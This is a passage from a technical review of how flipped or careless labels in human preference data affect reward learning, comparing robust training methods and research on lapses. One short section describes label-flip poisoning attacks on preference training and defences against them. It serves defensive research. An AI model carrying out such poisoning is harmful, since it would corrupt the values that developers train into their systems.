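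Finding every flip is even harder. If half the labels on 100 comparisons are flips and every gap is 3, the chance of classifying all 100 correctly is below 1%. Luo and colleagues show that perfect classification becomes likely once every gap is somewhat larger than the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 10,000 comparisons that logarithm is 9.2, and few data sets consist entirely of pairs with gaps that large.

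Nobody can detect flipped labels on close comparisons, but they still compress the fitted values. Researchers can use an error rate measured on easy questions to correct for this on average, but not to identify which labels were wrong.

### Dropping, adjusting or reversing suspicious labels

In practice, analysts have to infer the gaps from the same labels they suspect are wrong. Most methods alternate between fitting the values and reducing the influence of labels that contradict the fit.

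The simplest approach is to drop the least likely labels. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) drops a fixed share of the comparisons, refits the values to the rest, and repeats until the likelihood barely improves. The analyst must choose this share. If it is too high, the method deletes honest choices and makes raters look more consistent than they are, as Copas warned about outlier-resistant fitting in general. Suppose 1,000 comparisons all have a gap of 1 and contain no slips, so about 269 labels favour the worse answer. Dropping the least likely 5% removes 50 of them and raises the estimated gap from 1 to 1.2.

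*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents R3M, a method that keeps every comparison but adds a separate correction to each fitted gap before calculating the probability of the label. A penalty of λ per unit of correction keeps most corrections at zero. If d is the fitted gap in favour of the recorded winner, the best correction is ln(1/λ − 1) − d, or zero if that is negative.

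With λ = 0.5, R3M applies a correction of 10 to a label that contradicts a fitted gap of 10. This raises the label's probability from 0.005% to 50% and halves its pull on the fitted gap, from 1 to 0.5. Every corrected label has a pull of λ, even one that contradicts a gap of 100, so R3M limits the influence of a misclick but never removes it.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the data set. A constant slip rate does not meet this condition, because doubling the data doubles the slips. They also tested R3M on simulated robots, reversing the labels on the clearest pairs in each batch. When they reversed the clearest 6%, a four-legged robot trained with R3M earned 92% of the return it would have earned with the true reward, compared with 88% for ordinary fitting. When they reversed the clearest quarter, the figures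 fell to 26% and 21%.

A redescending loss can reduce the pull of a surprising label to almost nothing. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) introduced one for language models, Hölder-DPO, in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. If the model gives a label probability P, Hölder-DPO multiplies the label's usual pull by a factor proportional to P^γ, where γ is normally 2. A label that contradicts a gap of 3 has a P of 0.047, so its factor is about 0.002.

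With γ = 2, the loss for one label is −3P² + 2P³, and the losses for a label and its reverse add up to −1 whatever P is. Random flips therefore scale the average loss without moving its minimum. But honest disagreement has the same effect on the loss as random flips. If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the best-fitting gap is infinite, just as it would be if every rater preferred A and 40% of the labels were reversed. Hölder-DPO can therefore recover which answer most raters prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that this loss is a coarse approximation to the one in their theory.

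If wrong labels have recognizable causes, an analyst can try to predict them. The FA-DPO method, from *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), uses the mixture likelihood from the previous section but gives each comparison its own flip rate. A logistic regression predicts that rate from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their wording is, and the fitted rewards. Training alternates between this regression and the language model. If the predicted flip rate is above 50%, the label counts as evidence for the answer the rater did not choose.

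They tested FA-DPO by flipping labels whenever a formula based on such features gave a high enough score. With 40% of labels flipped, a Llama 3.1 language model trained with FA-DPO ordered 79% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the best alternative. This is good evidence that the method can learn a pattern of errors when there is one. But the formula determined every flip, so the flips were far more predictable than real misclicks, which may depend only on the position of a button.

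### One update of a reliability weight

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO (October 2026), can discount a label or reverse it. Each label has a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, and the model gives the recorded label a probability of

wP + (1 − w)(1 − P),

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability. A weight of 1 means full trust, 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it. The mixture likelihood is the special case in which every label has a weight of 1 − ρ.

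With a free weight for every label, the model could fit any data set, so RW-DPO adds a penalty for lowering a weight. The penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1. It stops growing once a weight falls below a chosen level, so reversing a label adds only a limited penalty.

Before each update, RW-DPO divides the fitted gaps by a robust measure of their spread. Gaps grow during training, and without this step more and more labels would look suspicious. Suppose that a label contradicts a gap of 3 of these rescaled units. Its P is 0.047, and its agreement with the model, m = 2P − 1, is −0.905. The new weight is

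k(1 − m) / (2|m|(1 + k)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here k is the current strength of the penalty. In the settings that Luo and colleagues chose for recovering flips, k starts at 1.72, so the weight falls from 1 to 0.67.

The penalty weakens as the weight falls. In the second update, k is 1.14 and the weight drops to 0.56. If the fitted gap stayed the same, the next four updates would lower the weight to 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.24. Once the weight is below 0.3, k is 0, and the next update sets the weight to 0, which reverses the label. A label that contradicts a gap of 1.5 would settle at a weight of 0.71, and one that contradicts a gap of less than 1 would keep its full weight. In a real run, the method refits the values between updates, so the gaps also change.

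Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO recovers the direction of the true weights in a simple linear model even if a constant share of the labels is wrong, but only if the initial estimate already points in nearly the right direction. Errors that follow a feature can prevent the initial estimate from being that close. In the earlier example, where raters want accuracy but every label favours confidence, the first fit would reward confidence, and no label would contradict it.

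Xu and colleagues found something similar with FA-DPO. Some versions had a warm-up stage that prepares the error model before the main training. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, these versions ordered 97–99% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 77–85% for versions without the warm-up.

### Was Hölder-DPO the first redescending method?

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no alignment method before theirs was redescending. They examine DPO and four variants: conservative DPO (label smoothing), robust DPO (the unbiased loss), IPO and Dr. DPO. They omit the mixture likelihood, which Christiano and colleagues used to train reward models in 2017.

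Xu and colleagues derive how strongly a label pulls under the mixture likelihood. It is the ordinary pull multiplied by

(1 − 2ρ)P / ((1 − 2ρ)P + ρ).

This factor approaches zero as P does, so the mixture likelihood is redescending. The claim is therefore wrong about alignment methods in general, though it may still be right about the five losses that Fujisawa and colleagues examined.

The factor also equals the probability, given the label, that the rater was not lapsing. The mixture likelihood therefore already gives less weight to labels that are more likely to come from lapses, without classifying any label as right or wrong.

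Hölder-DPO starts discounting at much smaller gaps than the mixture does. At a gap of 1, its factor is 0.53 for a label that agrees with the fit and 0.07 for one that contradicts it. With ρ = 5%, the mixture factors are 0.93 and 0.83. The mixture's milder discount seems more appropriate, since more than a quarter of honest choices at that gap favour the worse answer. Hölder-DPO has the advantage of not needing a flip rate from the analyst, but the choice of γ strongly affects which labels it flags.

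### Are a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's data wrong?

Fujisawa and colleagues also use Hölder-DPO to estimate how many labels are wrong. In Anthropic's HH data, a widely used set of human comparisons of how helpful and harmless AI answers are, they estimated that about 25% of the labels were contaminated. If 25% of the labels were flipped, that would mean raters ignored the answers on half of all comparisons. Error rates on easy questions are mostly far lower.

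The estimate assumes that the model can reproduce the uncontaminated preferences exactly and that it gives wrong labels a probability close to zero. The second assumption is reasonable for misclicks on obvious pairs, but it fails for close pairs, where a wrong label may have a probability of 40%.

Their formula shows what happens when comparisons are close. With γ = 2, it simplifies to

estimated share = 1 − mean(P) × mean(P²) / mean(P³),

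where the means run over all the recorded labels. The result is zero if every label has the same probability, and it rises when some labels are much more probable than others. Suppose nobody ever slips, every comparison has a gap of 1, and the model is exactly right. Then 73% of the labels have a probability of 0.73 and the other 27% have a probability of 0.27, and the formula reports that 14% are contaminated. If half the comparisons are tied and the other half have a gap of 5, it reports 17%, again without a single slip. Ordinary Bradley–Terry noise could therefore account for much of the 25%.

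The estimate also depends on γ. In a test with film reviews in which 40% of the labels really were flips, Fujisawa and colleagues got these results:

| γ | Estimated share of flips | Flagged labels that were flips | Flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The last column follows from the other two, because the method flags as many labels as it estimates to be wrong. With γ = 6 the estimate is almost exactly right, but an analyst who didn't already know how many labels were wrong would have no reason to choose 6. Fujisawa and colleagues used γ = 2 as their standard setting.

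Bukharin and colleagues applied R3M to the HH data and gave a non-zero correction to only 1.2% of the labels, compared with 10.8% for a set of comparisons between summaries. These shares depend on λ, just as the Hölder-DPO estimate depends on γ, so neither 1.2% nor 25% measures the slip rate. When Bukharin and colleagues asked the language model Claude 3 to judge a sample of the same pairs, it agreed with the human label less often where R3M had made a correction, which suggests that R3M finds labels that are wrong or at least debatable.

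Fujisawa and colleagues' inspection of the HH data also suggests that misclicks are not the explanation. In many of the pairs they removed, the user asked for information that an AI system should refuse to give, and both answers gave it. Raters who have to choose between two bad answers may well choose inconsistently, and some of the flagged labels may be sincere minority views.

When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the flagged pairs, GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers more often, whichever training method was used. So flagging pairs this way can be a useful filter even if 25% is a poor estimate of how often raters choose by accident.

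### Tests with known flips

Detection is easiest to judge in simulations, where the experimenter knows which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues simulated raters who weigh up to 50 features of each answer, and reversed 5% or 10% of the labels, all on comparisons with a gap of at least 3.5. The last column of the table gives the angle between the true and estimated weights, which measures how well a method recovered the relative importance of the features:

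| Method | Flips flagged | Correct labels flagged | Flagged labels that were flips | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | – | – | – | 8.6° |
| Mixture likelihood | – | – | – | 5.3° |
| Dropping unlikely labels | 94% | 0.4% | 95% | 5.4° |
| Sparse corrections, as in R3M | 99% | 35% | 19% | 6.9° |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% | 6.4° |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% | 5.3° |

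PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, calculates the probabilities that a pair is correctly labelled, flipped or tied, and uses them to weight the losses for the three cases.

RW-DPO found 95% of the flips, and 91% of the labels it flagged were flips. Dropping the least likely labels did about as well. The mixture likelihood recovered the direction just as accurately without flagging any labels. For an analyst who only wants to know what raters value, identifying individual flips seems to add little to a good model of the error rate. Identifying them may be more useful for checking raters or cleaning a data set for others to use.

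These conditions were favourable because the gaps were large, with a standard deviation of 4, and every method could tune its settings on a separate set of correct labels, which analysts rarely have. When Luo and colleagues allowed flips on any comparison with a gap of at least 1.5, RW-DPO found 70% of the flips instead of 95%. Flagging a label usually meant giving it less weight rather than reversing it. With the settings from the worked example, which allow reversal more readily, RW-DPO reversed 56% of the flips with gaps of at least 3.5, and 99% of its reversals were correct.

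Tuning can also go wrong when no labels are flipped. In one set of simulations without flips, plain Bradley–Terry estimates were off by 16% of the length of the true weight vector. The error was 18% for RW-DPO, 31% for the mixture likelihood and 72% for dropping unlikely labels. The last two did badly because every available setting assumed some errors. When 40% of the labels were flipped and the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, no method recovered the direction of the true weight vector.

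Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a data set whose original labels come from an AI system. They reversed labels at random, so close comparisons were as likely to be wrong as obvious ones. A separate reward model judged the finished models' answers against those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% therefore means that training on the altered labels did no harm:

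| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative and robust DPO both received the true flip rate. Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO, as expected from a method that applies the error rate a second time. Robust DPO recovered part of the loss. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO stayed above 50% even with 30% of the labels flipped.

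RW-DPO did this while finding only 30–31% of the flips. With 10% of the labels flipped, it flagged about 610 of the 1,985 flips and about 1,930 of the 17,867 correct labels. Reversing all the flagged labels would have raised the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 17%. Luo and colleagues chose settings that only reduce the weight of suspicious labels, and their proof does not cover those settings.

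Finding flipped labels can't explain most of the improvement in win rates. PLC-DPO did as well as RW-DPO, although its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. Both methods also beat plain DPO when Luo and colleagues flipped no labels. Some of the original labels may have been wrong, or giving less weight to contradictory labels may help training for other reasons.

The model trained with RW-DPO was also worse at predicting preferences. With 30% of the labels flipped, it ordered 61% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 65% for plain DPO and 67% for conservative DPO, which had the lowest win rate. Someone who wanted to infer what raters prefer, rather than produce better answers, might reasonably choose a different method based on this experiment.

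### When someone chooses which labels to flip

An attacker, unlike someone who slips by accident, can choose the label flips that do the most damage to the fitted values. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show that, in a simple class of models, the damage from a flip is proportional to how much the two answers differ in their features. Their defence removes the comparisons with the largest differences without trying to identify which labels are wrong. When they reversed the 30% of labels with the most potential for damage, the defence reduced the KL divergence between the trained model and one trained on correct labels from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attacker who chose flips to push the model towards a particular target, it reduced the divergence by only 9% compared with the same training without the defence. It is also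 a wasteful way to deal with accidental slips, because it discards 30% of the data, including many correct labels on pairs that differ clearly. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who sees each correct label before deciding whether to reverse it. Their method sets each comparison's weight before the label arrives, and gives less weight to comparisons involving features for which there is little data so far, because one false label could do the most harm there.

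## Are lapses random, and when is an apparent mistake a preference?

A model with a constant lapse rate assumes that lapses have no purpose and are equally likely on any comparison and at any moment. The assumption that they have no purpose matters most for preference learning. If people sometimes choose a worse-looking option for a reason, a correction that treats the choice as an error discards information about what they want.

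### Lapses as exploration

The strongest challenge to these assumptions comes from *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, in which Pisupati and colleagues trained rats to judge whether a one-second series of events was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. The events were clicks, flashes, or both together at the same rate. Rats earned a drop of water for choosing the right-hand port after a fast series or the left-hand port after a slow one. Over 347,537 trials, 17 rats had an average lapse rate of 17% with flashes alone and 21% with clicks alone, but only 6% with both.

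Slips of movement can't explain this difference, because all three kinds of trial end with the same movement. Plain inattention doesn't explain it either, because if the three kinds come in random order, a rat that sometimes misses a whole trial should miss each kind equally often.

To test whether clicks and flashes together reduce lapses by attracting more attention, the researchers gave five rats extra trials in which the clicks were informative but the flashes always came at 12 per second, too close to the boundary to help. These trials were just as conspicuous, yet the rats lapsed more often than when both senses were informative, and about as often as with clicks alone.

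This is good evidence against the idea that rats lapse because they miss whole trials, but weaker evidence against the idea that they miss only the clicks or only the flashes. If a rat missed the flashes on 17% of trials and the clicks on 21%, independently, it would miss both on 3.6% of trials, which is not far from the observed 6%. When the flashes carried no information, missing the clicks would be enough to cause a lapse.

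Pisupati and colleagues propose instead that the rats were exploring. A rat that isn't sure how much reward each port gives can learn by occasionally trying the one that looks worse. In their model, the rat has a range of plausible values for each action, draws one at random from each range, and takes the action with the higher value. The more uncertain the rat is, the more the ranges overlap and the more often it picks the action that seems worse on average. Uncertainty lasts longer when the series is hard to judge, because a rat that can't tell whether the series was fast learns less from being rewarded for going right.

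In a sharper test, the researchers raised the reward for correct rightward choices from 24 to 36 microlitres of water for three rats and lowered it to 16 for three others. If lapses were slips, these changes should not have affected them. If lapses were guesses by inattentive rats, a larger reward on the right should have drawn more guesses to the right, causing fewer lapses after fast series but more after slow ones. The larger reward did reduce lapses after fast series, and the smaller one increased them, but lapses after slow series did not change. In another test, five rats received water for half of their wrong leftward choices after fast series, and only lapses after fast series increased.

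The Boltzmann model can produce this pattern. Suppose a drop of water is worth 2.2 noise units more than nothing. The difference in value between the two ports then can't exceed 2.2, so the rat chooses wrongly about 10% of the time even when the series is obvious. Multiplying the drop's size by 1.5 lowers that rate to 3.6%, and dividing it by 1.5 raises the rate to 19%. An error rate that levels off as the stimulus gets clearer may therefore still depend on value.

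On some trials, though, a light showed the rats which port had water, and they chose wrongly only about 1% of the time or less, whatever the size of the reward. A fixed noise scale can't explain this, so the noise must have been smaller when the rats were certain, as the exploration model predicts. That 1% is probably a better estimate of how often these rats made true slips than the 17% or 21%.

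Assuming a constant lapse rate also distorted the other estimates. When the researchers fitted one rate to all three kinds of trial, the rats seemed to combine sight and sound better than is mathematically possible. This disappeared when they fitted a separate rate to each kind. It is therefore unsafe to share one rate across conditions, as Palamedes does by default, when some conditions are much harder than others.

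*Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* (Ebitz, Sleezer and colleagues, 2019) reports similar evidence from two monkeys. The monkeys earned rewards by choosing pictures with a particular colour or shape, and the rule changed without warning after 15 correct choices. The researchers counted lapses in the ten trials before each change, when the monkeys knew the rule. In sessions with more lapses, the outcome of one choice had more effect on the next (a correlation of 0.49 across 89 sessions), and the monkeys abandoned old rules faster. If the lapses came from fatigue, the monkeys should have learned less in those sessions. After long-term exposure to cocaine, the monkeys lapsed less and persisted more with old rules. The correlation doesn't prove that the monkeys lapsed in order to learn, but it is hard to explain by simple disengagement.

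People also choose options they have reason to think are worse. In *Pupil dilation and response slowing distinguish deliberate explorative choices* (Kozunova, Sayfulina and colleagues, 2022), people chose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which won 70% of the time and the other 30%. After they had learned to prefer the better symbol, they still chose the worse one on 17% of trials. Those choices took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for steady choices of the better symbol. In blocks where people had not learned which symbol was better, the two kinds of choice took about the same time.

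Kozunova and colleagues interpret the slow choices as deliberate exploration. The delay suggests these were not slips, but it could also reflect doubt. People met the learning criterion after about 12 trials on average, which is too few to be certain about odds of 70% and 30%.

Exploration probably matters less for people who rate AI answers. Raters usually don't find out whether a choice was right, so they learn nothing by choosing the worse answer. Exploration matters more in records of films watched or meals ordered. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish instead of their favourite may be finding out whether they like it. If so, it would be wrong to infer that they dislike the favourite or to treat the order as a misclick.

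### Lapses that come in runs

Lapses may also be more likely at some times than at others. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, propose that animals switch between engaged and disengaged states that last for many trials. They studied 37 mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right.

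Their hidden Markov model assumes that a mouse is in one of several unobserved states on each trial. Each state has its own logistic curve for the probability of choosing right, with separate weights for the stimulus, a bias to one side, the previous choice and the side of the previous stimulus. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving from each state to any other before the next trial. The constant lapse-rate model is a special case with two states. The stimulus has no weight in one state, and the chance of lapsing on the next trial does not depend on the current state.

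For every mouse, a model with three states predicted new choices better than the constant-rate model. In one state the mouse was engaged, and in the other two it was biased to the left or the right. Engaged periods lasted 24 trials for the median mouse, and biased periods lasted 12 or 13. With a constant lapse rate of 20%, a run of lapses would last 1.25 trials on average.

Response times provide independent support, because the model did not use them. They differed between engaged and disengaged periods in all 37 mice, and the most extreme times came from disengaged periods. The switching model also predicted choices better than one in which the mouse's strategy drifted gradually. In later work, *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* finds that recent choices, stimuli and rewards help predict the switches, and *Decision-making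 dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links them to the animal's arousal and movements.

The disengaged mice favoured one side but still responded weakly to the stimulus, so their choices were not random. The paper's main example mouse was right on about 60% of trials in its biased states.

Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, attribute some lapses to the preceding choices and rewards. In their model, an animal gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold for left or right, and recent outcomes move the starting point towards one side. An animal that starts close to the left threshold may reach it before strong evidence for the right has built up. Averaged over many trials, these errors look like a constant lapse rate, but sufficiently strong evidence would prevent them, so the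 curve is heavy-tailed. Adding this effect improved the fit for 147 of 152 rats. But only about 17% of lapses varied with recent history, so most need another explanation.

The human evidence is weaker. Ashwood and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 27 people compared moving dots, and found that a model with two or three states described 24 of them better than a model with a constant lapse rate. People switched states six times in a typical session. But they responded to the stimulus in both of the main states, which differed mostly in which answer they favoured, so they were changing their bias more than losing attention.

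*Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates between external and internal modes* (Weilnhammer, Stuke and colleagues, 2023) combined 66 experiments with 4,317 people. Across the whole group, being right on one trial predicted being right on later ones for up to 15 trials, even after allowing for difficulty. For individuals, the effect lasted about three trials. People also repeated their previous answer slightly more often when they were wrong (56%) than when they were right (52%). This is good evidence that human errors cluster, but not necessarily that lapses do, because people answered only 73% of the questions correctly and many of their errors were probably ordinary misperceptions.

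### What the order of the errors reveals

Suppose two raters each judge 30 comparisons that are so obvious that an attentive person never gets one wrong:

| Rater | Answers in order (✓ right, ✗ wrong) |
|---|---|
| A | ✓✓✓✓✗ ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✓✗ ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✓✗ ✓✓✓✓✓ |
| B | ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✗✓ ✗✗✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✓✓ |

Both raters made three errors, which suggests a lapse rate of 20%, since half of random answers are right. A constant-rate model gives the two records the same probability. In a switching model with the same average lapse rate, an attentive rater has a 2.5% chance of losing attention before each comparison and an inattentive one has a 10% chance of regaining it, so inattention lasts for ten comparisons on average. Under this model, B's record is about 3,200 times as probable as A's.

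The order can also reveal lapses that happened to produce the right answer. B got comparison 15 right but 14 and 16 wrong. The probability that 15 was a lucky guess is 11% under the constant-rate model and 99% under the switching model. The switching model's figure would be almost the same if comparison 15 had been a close one, so the labels before and after a close comparison can reveal a lapse that can't be detected from its own label.

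Clustered lapses can therefore be less harmful than scattered ones if the analyst models them. Scattered lapses at a rate of 20% raise the number of close comparisons needed by about 56%. The increase would be only 25% if the analyst could identify and drop every lapse.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic noise estimation*, provide a simple way to do this with any model that assigns probabilities to choices, which would include the Bradley–Terry model. The person is either engaged, and follows the model, or chooses at random. The method repeats three steps:

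1. It predicts the next choice by averaging the model's prediction with random choice, weighted by the current probability that the person is engaged.
2. It updates that probability with Bayes' rule after seeing the choice.
3. It allows for the chance that the person changes state before the next choice.

For rater B, the estimated chance of a lapse is 4.5% just before comparison 14. The error on comparison 14 raises it to 90% for comparison 15, and the right answer there lowers it to 74%. After the next two errors it is back at 90%, and four right answers in a row lower it to 21%. These estimates use only earlier choices. Ashwood and colleagues also use later choices, as in the 99% figure above.

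Li and colleagues tested their method against a constant lapse rate on four published data sets. Their method fitted significantly better in two, including one with 504 people who played a gambling game, and there was no clear difference in the other two. The log-likelihood improved by between 0.2% and 1.2% for the median person, and by much more for a few people. In the two data sets with response times, the choices that the method identified as disengaged tended to be unusually fast or unusually slow.

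A constant lapse rate seems adequate for most people in these experiments, and the switching model helps with the few who lose attention for long periods. Raters who work through hundreds of comparisons may have such periods more often, although none of these studies tested them. A model with only an engaged state and a random one doesn't fit single misclicks, because each one raises the estimated probability of a longer lapse. For raters, it would make sense to combine a small constant slip rate with a separate inattentive state.

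### When a minority looks careless

All these methods need a way to decide which choices are surprising. A model fitted to everyone's choices mostly reflects the majority, so a sincere choice by someone with unusual preferences can look like a slip.

Suppose 5% of raters use a screen reader, software that reads text aloud. They prefer a plain paragraph to a table by 5 noise units, while everyone else prefers the table by 5. If each rater compares the two once, 5.6% of the labels will favour the paragraph. The share would also be 5.6% if everyone preferred the table by 5 and slips reversed 5% of the labels. Both explanations fit these data equally well, so no statistical method can distinguish them without further information.

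An ordinary Bradley–Terry model estimates a gap of 2.8 in favour of the table. Correcting for a flip rate of 5% raises the gap to 5, as if nobody needed the paragraph. Suppose a developer uses these values to train a language model that originally wrote tables and paragraphs equally often, with a penalty constant of 1 as in the earlier example. The trained model will write the paragraph 5.6% of the time without the correction and 0.7% of the time with it, so the correction removes most of the minority's already small influence.

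Redescending methods do the most harm where people disagree most strongly. Learning the causes of errors may not help either. FA-DPO, for example, predicts flips from features of the answers, so it might learn that labels favouring paragraphs over tables are usually errors, even if they reflect a real preference.

Survey researchers face the same problem with person-fit indices, which Vogelsmeier, Uglanova and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates*. Some of these indices measure how far a person's answers depart from the typical pattern in the sample, so an honest person with unusual views could score the same as a careless one.

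### Telling the two apart

One response is to estimate a separate error rate for each person, which requires rater identifiers and enough choices from each rater. By itself, this could make things worse for the minority. If a screen-reader user judges 100 pairs and prefers the paragraph to the table in all 20 that include a table, a model with one set of values for everyone may estimate this person's error rate at about 20% and therefore give less weight to their other choices too.

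The error rate should therefore be estimated from questions that taste can't affect, such as the temperature at which water boils. Someone who reverses 20% of their choices has only about a 0.1% chance of getting 30 such questions right. If the screen-reader user gets all 30 right, the preference for paragraphs is very unlikely to be carelessness.

Another approach is to look for people who contradict themselves instead of people who disagree with the majority. Vogelsmeier and colleagues tried this with 71 people who answered short surveys on their phones up to six times a day for two weeks. Their model lets people switch between an attentive state and a careless one, in which they favour certain points on the scale whatever the question. Someone who agrees that their current activity makes them happy, and also that it leaves a lot to be desired, may be answering carelessly. Detecting people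 who give the same answer to everything requires questions worded in opposite directions.

Even this approach assumes that attentive people are alike in some respects. In simulations, it still worked when the questions reflected the underlying trait more strongly for some attentive people than for others. It became unreliable when attentive people differed in which questions went together. So a minority whose answers follow a different pattern could look careless, even if each of them answers consistently.

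Repeating a question gives more direct evidence. Suppose 5% of raters strongly prefer the paragraph, the rest strongly prefer the table, and slips reverse 2% of choices. A rater who chooses the paragraph once has a 72% chance of preferring it. If they choose it again when shown the same pair, the chance rises to 99%. A new pair that also contrasts a paragraph with a table could serve as a repeat.

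A repeated question has to come long enough after the first choice that one spell of inattention can't explain both answers. A rater who clicks "left" without looking for ten comparisons will give the same answer twice if the question returns within those ten with the options on the same sides. Repeating a question also can't distinguish a preference from a stable mistake, such as the belief that water boils at 50 degrees, so an analyst needs outside knowledge of which questions have a correct answer.

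The most complete solution is to model several groups of people, each with its own values, and include a lapse rate within each group. Harless and Camerer did something similar for lotteries. This approach requires several choices from each person, especially when preferences are weak, so it can't work with one anonymous label per pair. Suppose 5% of raters prefer the paragraph by only 1 noise unit, while everyone else prefers the table by 1. Even without lapses, the analyst needs about six choices on average from a member of the minority to reach even odds that the person belongs to it, and about 16 to reach odds of 99 to 1.

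Adding enough groups can also lead to the opposite error, mistaking careless raters for a minority with unusual tastes. In such a model, a rater who always chooses at random looks like someone who values every option equally, and one who misread the instruction as "pick the worse answer" looks like someone with reversed values. Questions with known answers help here too, because a rater who misread the instruction will also get those wrong.

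A developer who has identified the groups correctly still has to decide whose values the system should follow. A single reward function that averages over all raters will favour the table, because 95% of them prefer it. Serving both groups would require a system that can give different answers to different users, and a way to tell which users want the paragraph.

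## How can data collection make slips easier to recognise?

Many of the difficulties described so far come from data sets that record one anonymous label per pair. Even an analyst who knows the true values often can't tell whether a single surprising label was a slip. Developers can learn more if they include questions whose answers they already know, ask some questions twice and record how long each choice takes.

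### Catch questions

Developers can add catch questions to preference data, much as perception researchers use catch trials. One way is to pair a good answer with an answer to a different question. The reward gap between the two answers has to be very large. At a gap of 5, Boltzmann noise alone produces errors on 0.67% of comparisons, so a true flip rate of 1% would look like 1.7%. At a gap of 10, the noise adds almost nothing.

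Distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 5% takes about 180 catch questions. The analyst concludes that the rate is 5% after five or more errors, and 1% after fewer. This conclusion is wrong about 4% of the time when the true rate is 1%, and about 5% of the time when it is 5%. Distinguishing a lapse rate of 1% from one of 5% takes about 365 questions, because half of all lapses give the right answer.

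Few raters will answer enough catch questions to give a precise estimate of their individual error rates. Ten questions each are enough to expose someone who isn't reading, but a rater with a 5% error rate still has a 60% chance of getting all ten right. To estimate the average error rate, it is better to spread the questions over many raters, since a few people often make most of the errors. It also helps to spread them over the whole session, since inattention comes in spells.

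### Asking the same question again

Independent slips rarely hit the same question twice. If they reverse 2% of choices, the majority of three answers to an obvious question will be wrong only about 0.12% of the time. This depends heavily on independence. In the next table, 2% of first answers are wrong in every row:

| Cause of the errors | Wrong twice | Wrong three times |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
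| Inattention throughout 4% of sessions, with random clicks | 1% | 0.5% |
| Inattention throughout 4% of sessions, always clicking the same side | 2% | 2% |

Swapping the two options when a question is repeated exposes raters who always click the same side. Repeating the question in a different session helps with both kinds of inattention.

Memory also weakens the evidence from repeated questions. If raters remember their first answer on 30% of repeats and give it again, they will make the same error twice 0.63% of the time, about 16 times as often as they would if their slips were independent.

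*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small repeat test with AI answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

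Slips can't plausibly explain most of the changes. If they explained all of them, the flip rate would be 20%, far above most error rates on easy questions. Some preferences were probably weak or had changed, and some participants may have switched to the "about the same" option. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs because those seemed more consistent. That is sensible, but the difference in consistency between the two groups is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

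Researchers can repeat a question with a small change and check whether the answers are consistent. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) asked raters whether an AI agent should use a tool to get fresh information or answer directly. Raters judged each conversation with three different time gaps before the user's last message. Information goes out of date, so someone who wants the tool after a short gap should also want it after a long one. Four of the eight possible sets of answers break this rule. Someone who clicks at random has a 50% chance of breaking it on one conversation and a 97% chance of breaking it at least once in five. Single slips are harder to catch. If a rater wants the tool only after the two longer gaps, just one of the three possible slips breaks the rule.

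### What response times add

People usually choose faster when one option is much better. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, found that when people faced the same choice between sums of money again, they were more likely to reverse their slow choices than their fast ones. A reversal is therefore better evidence of a slip when the original choice was fast, because a slow choice that someone later reverses was probably a close call.

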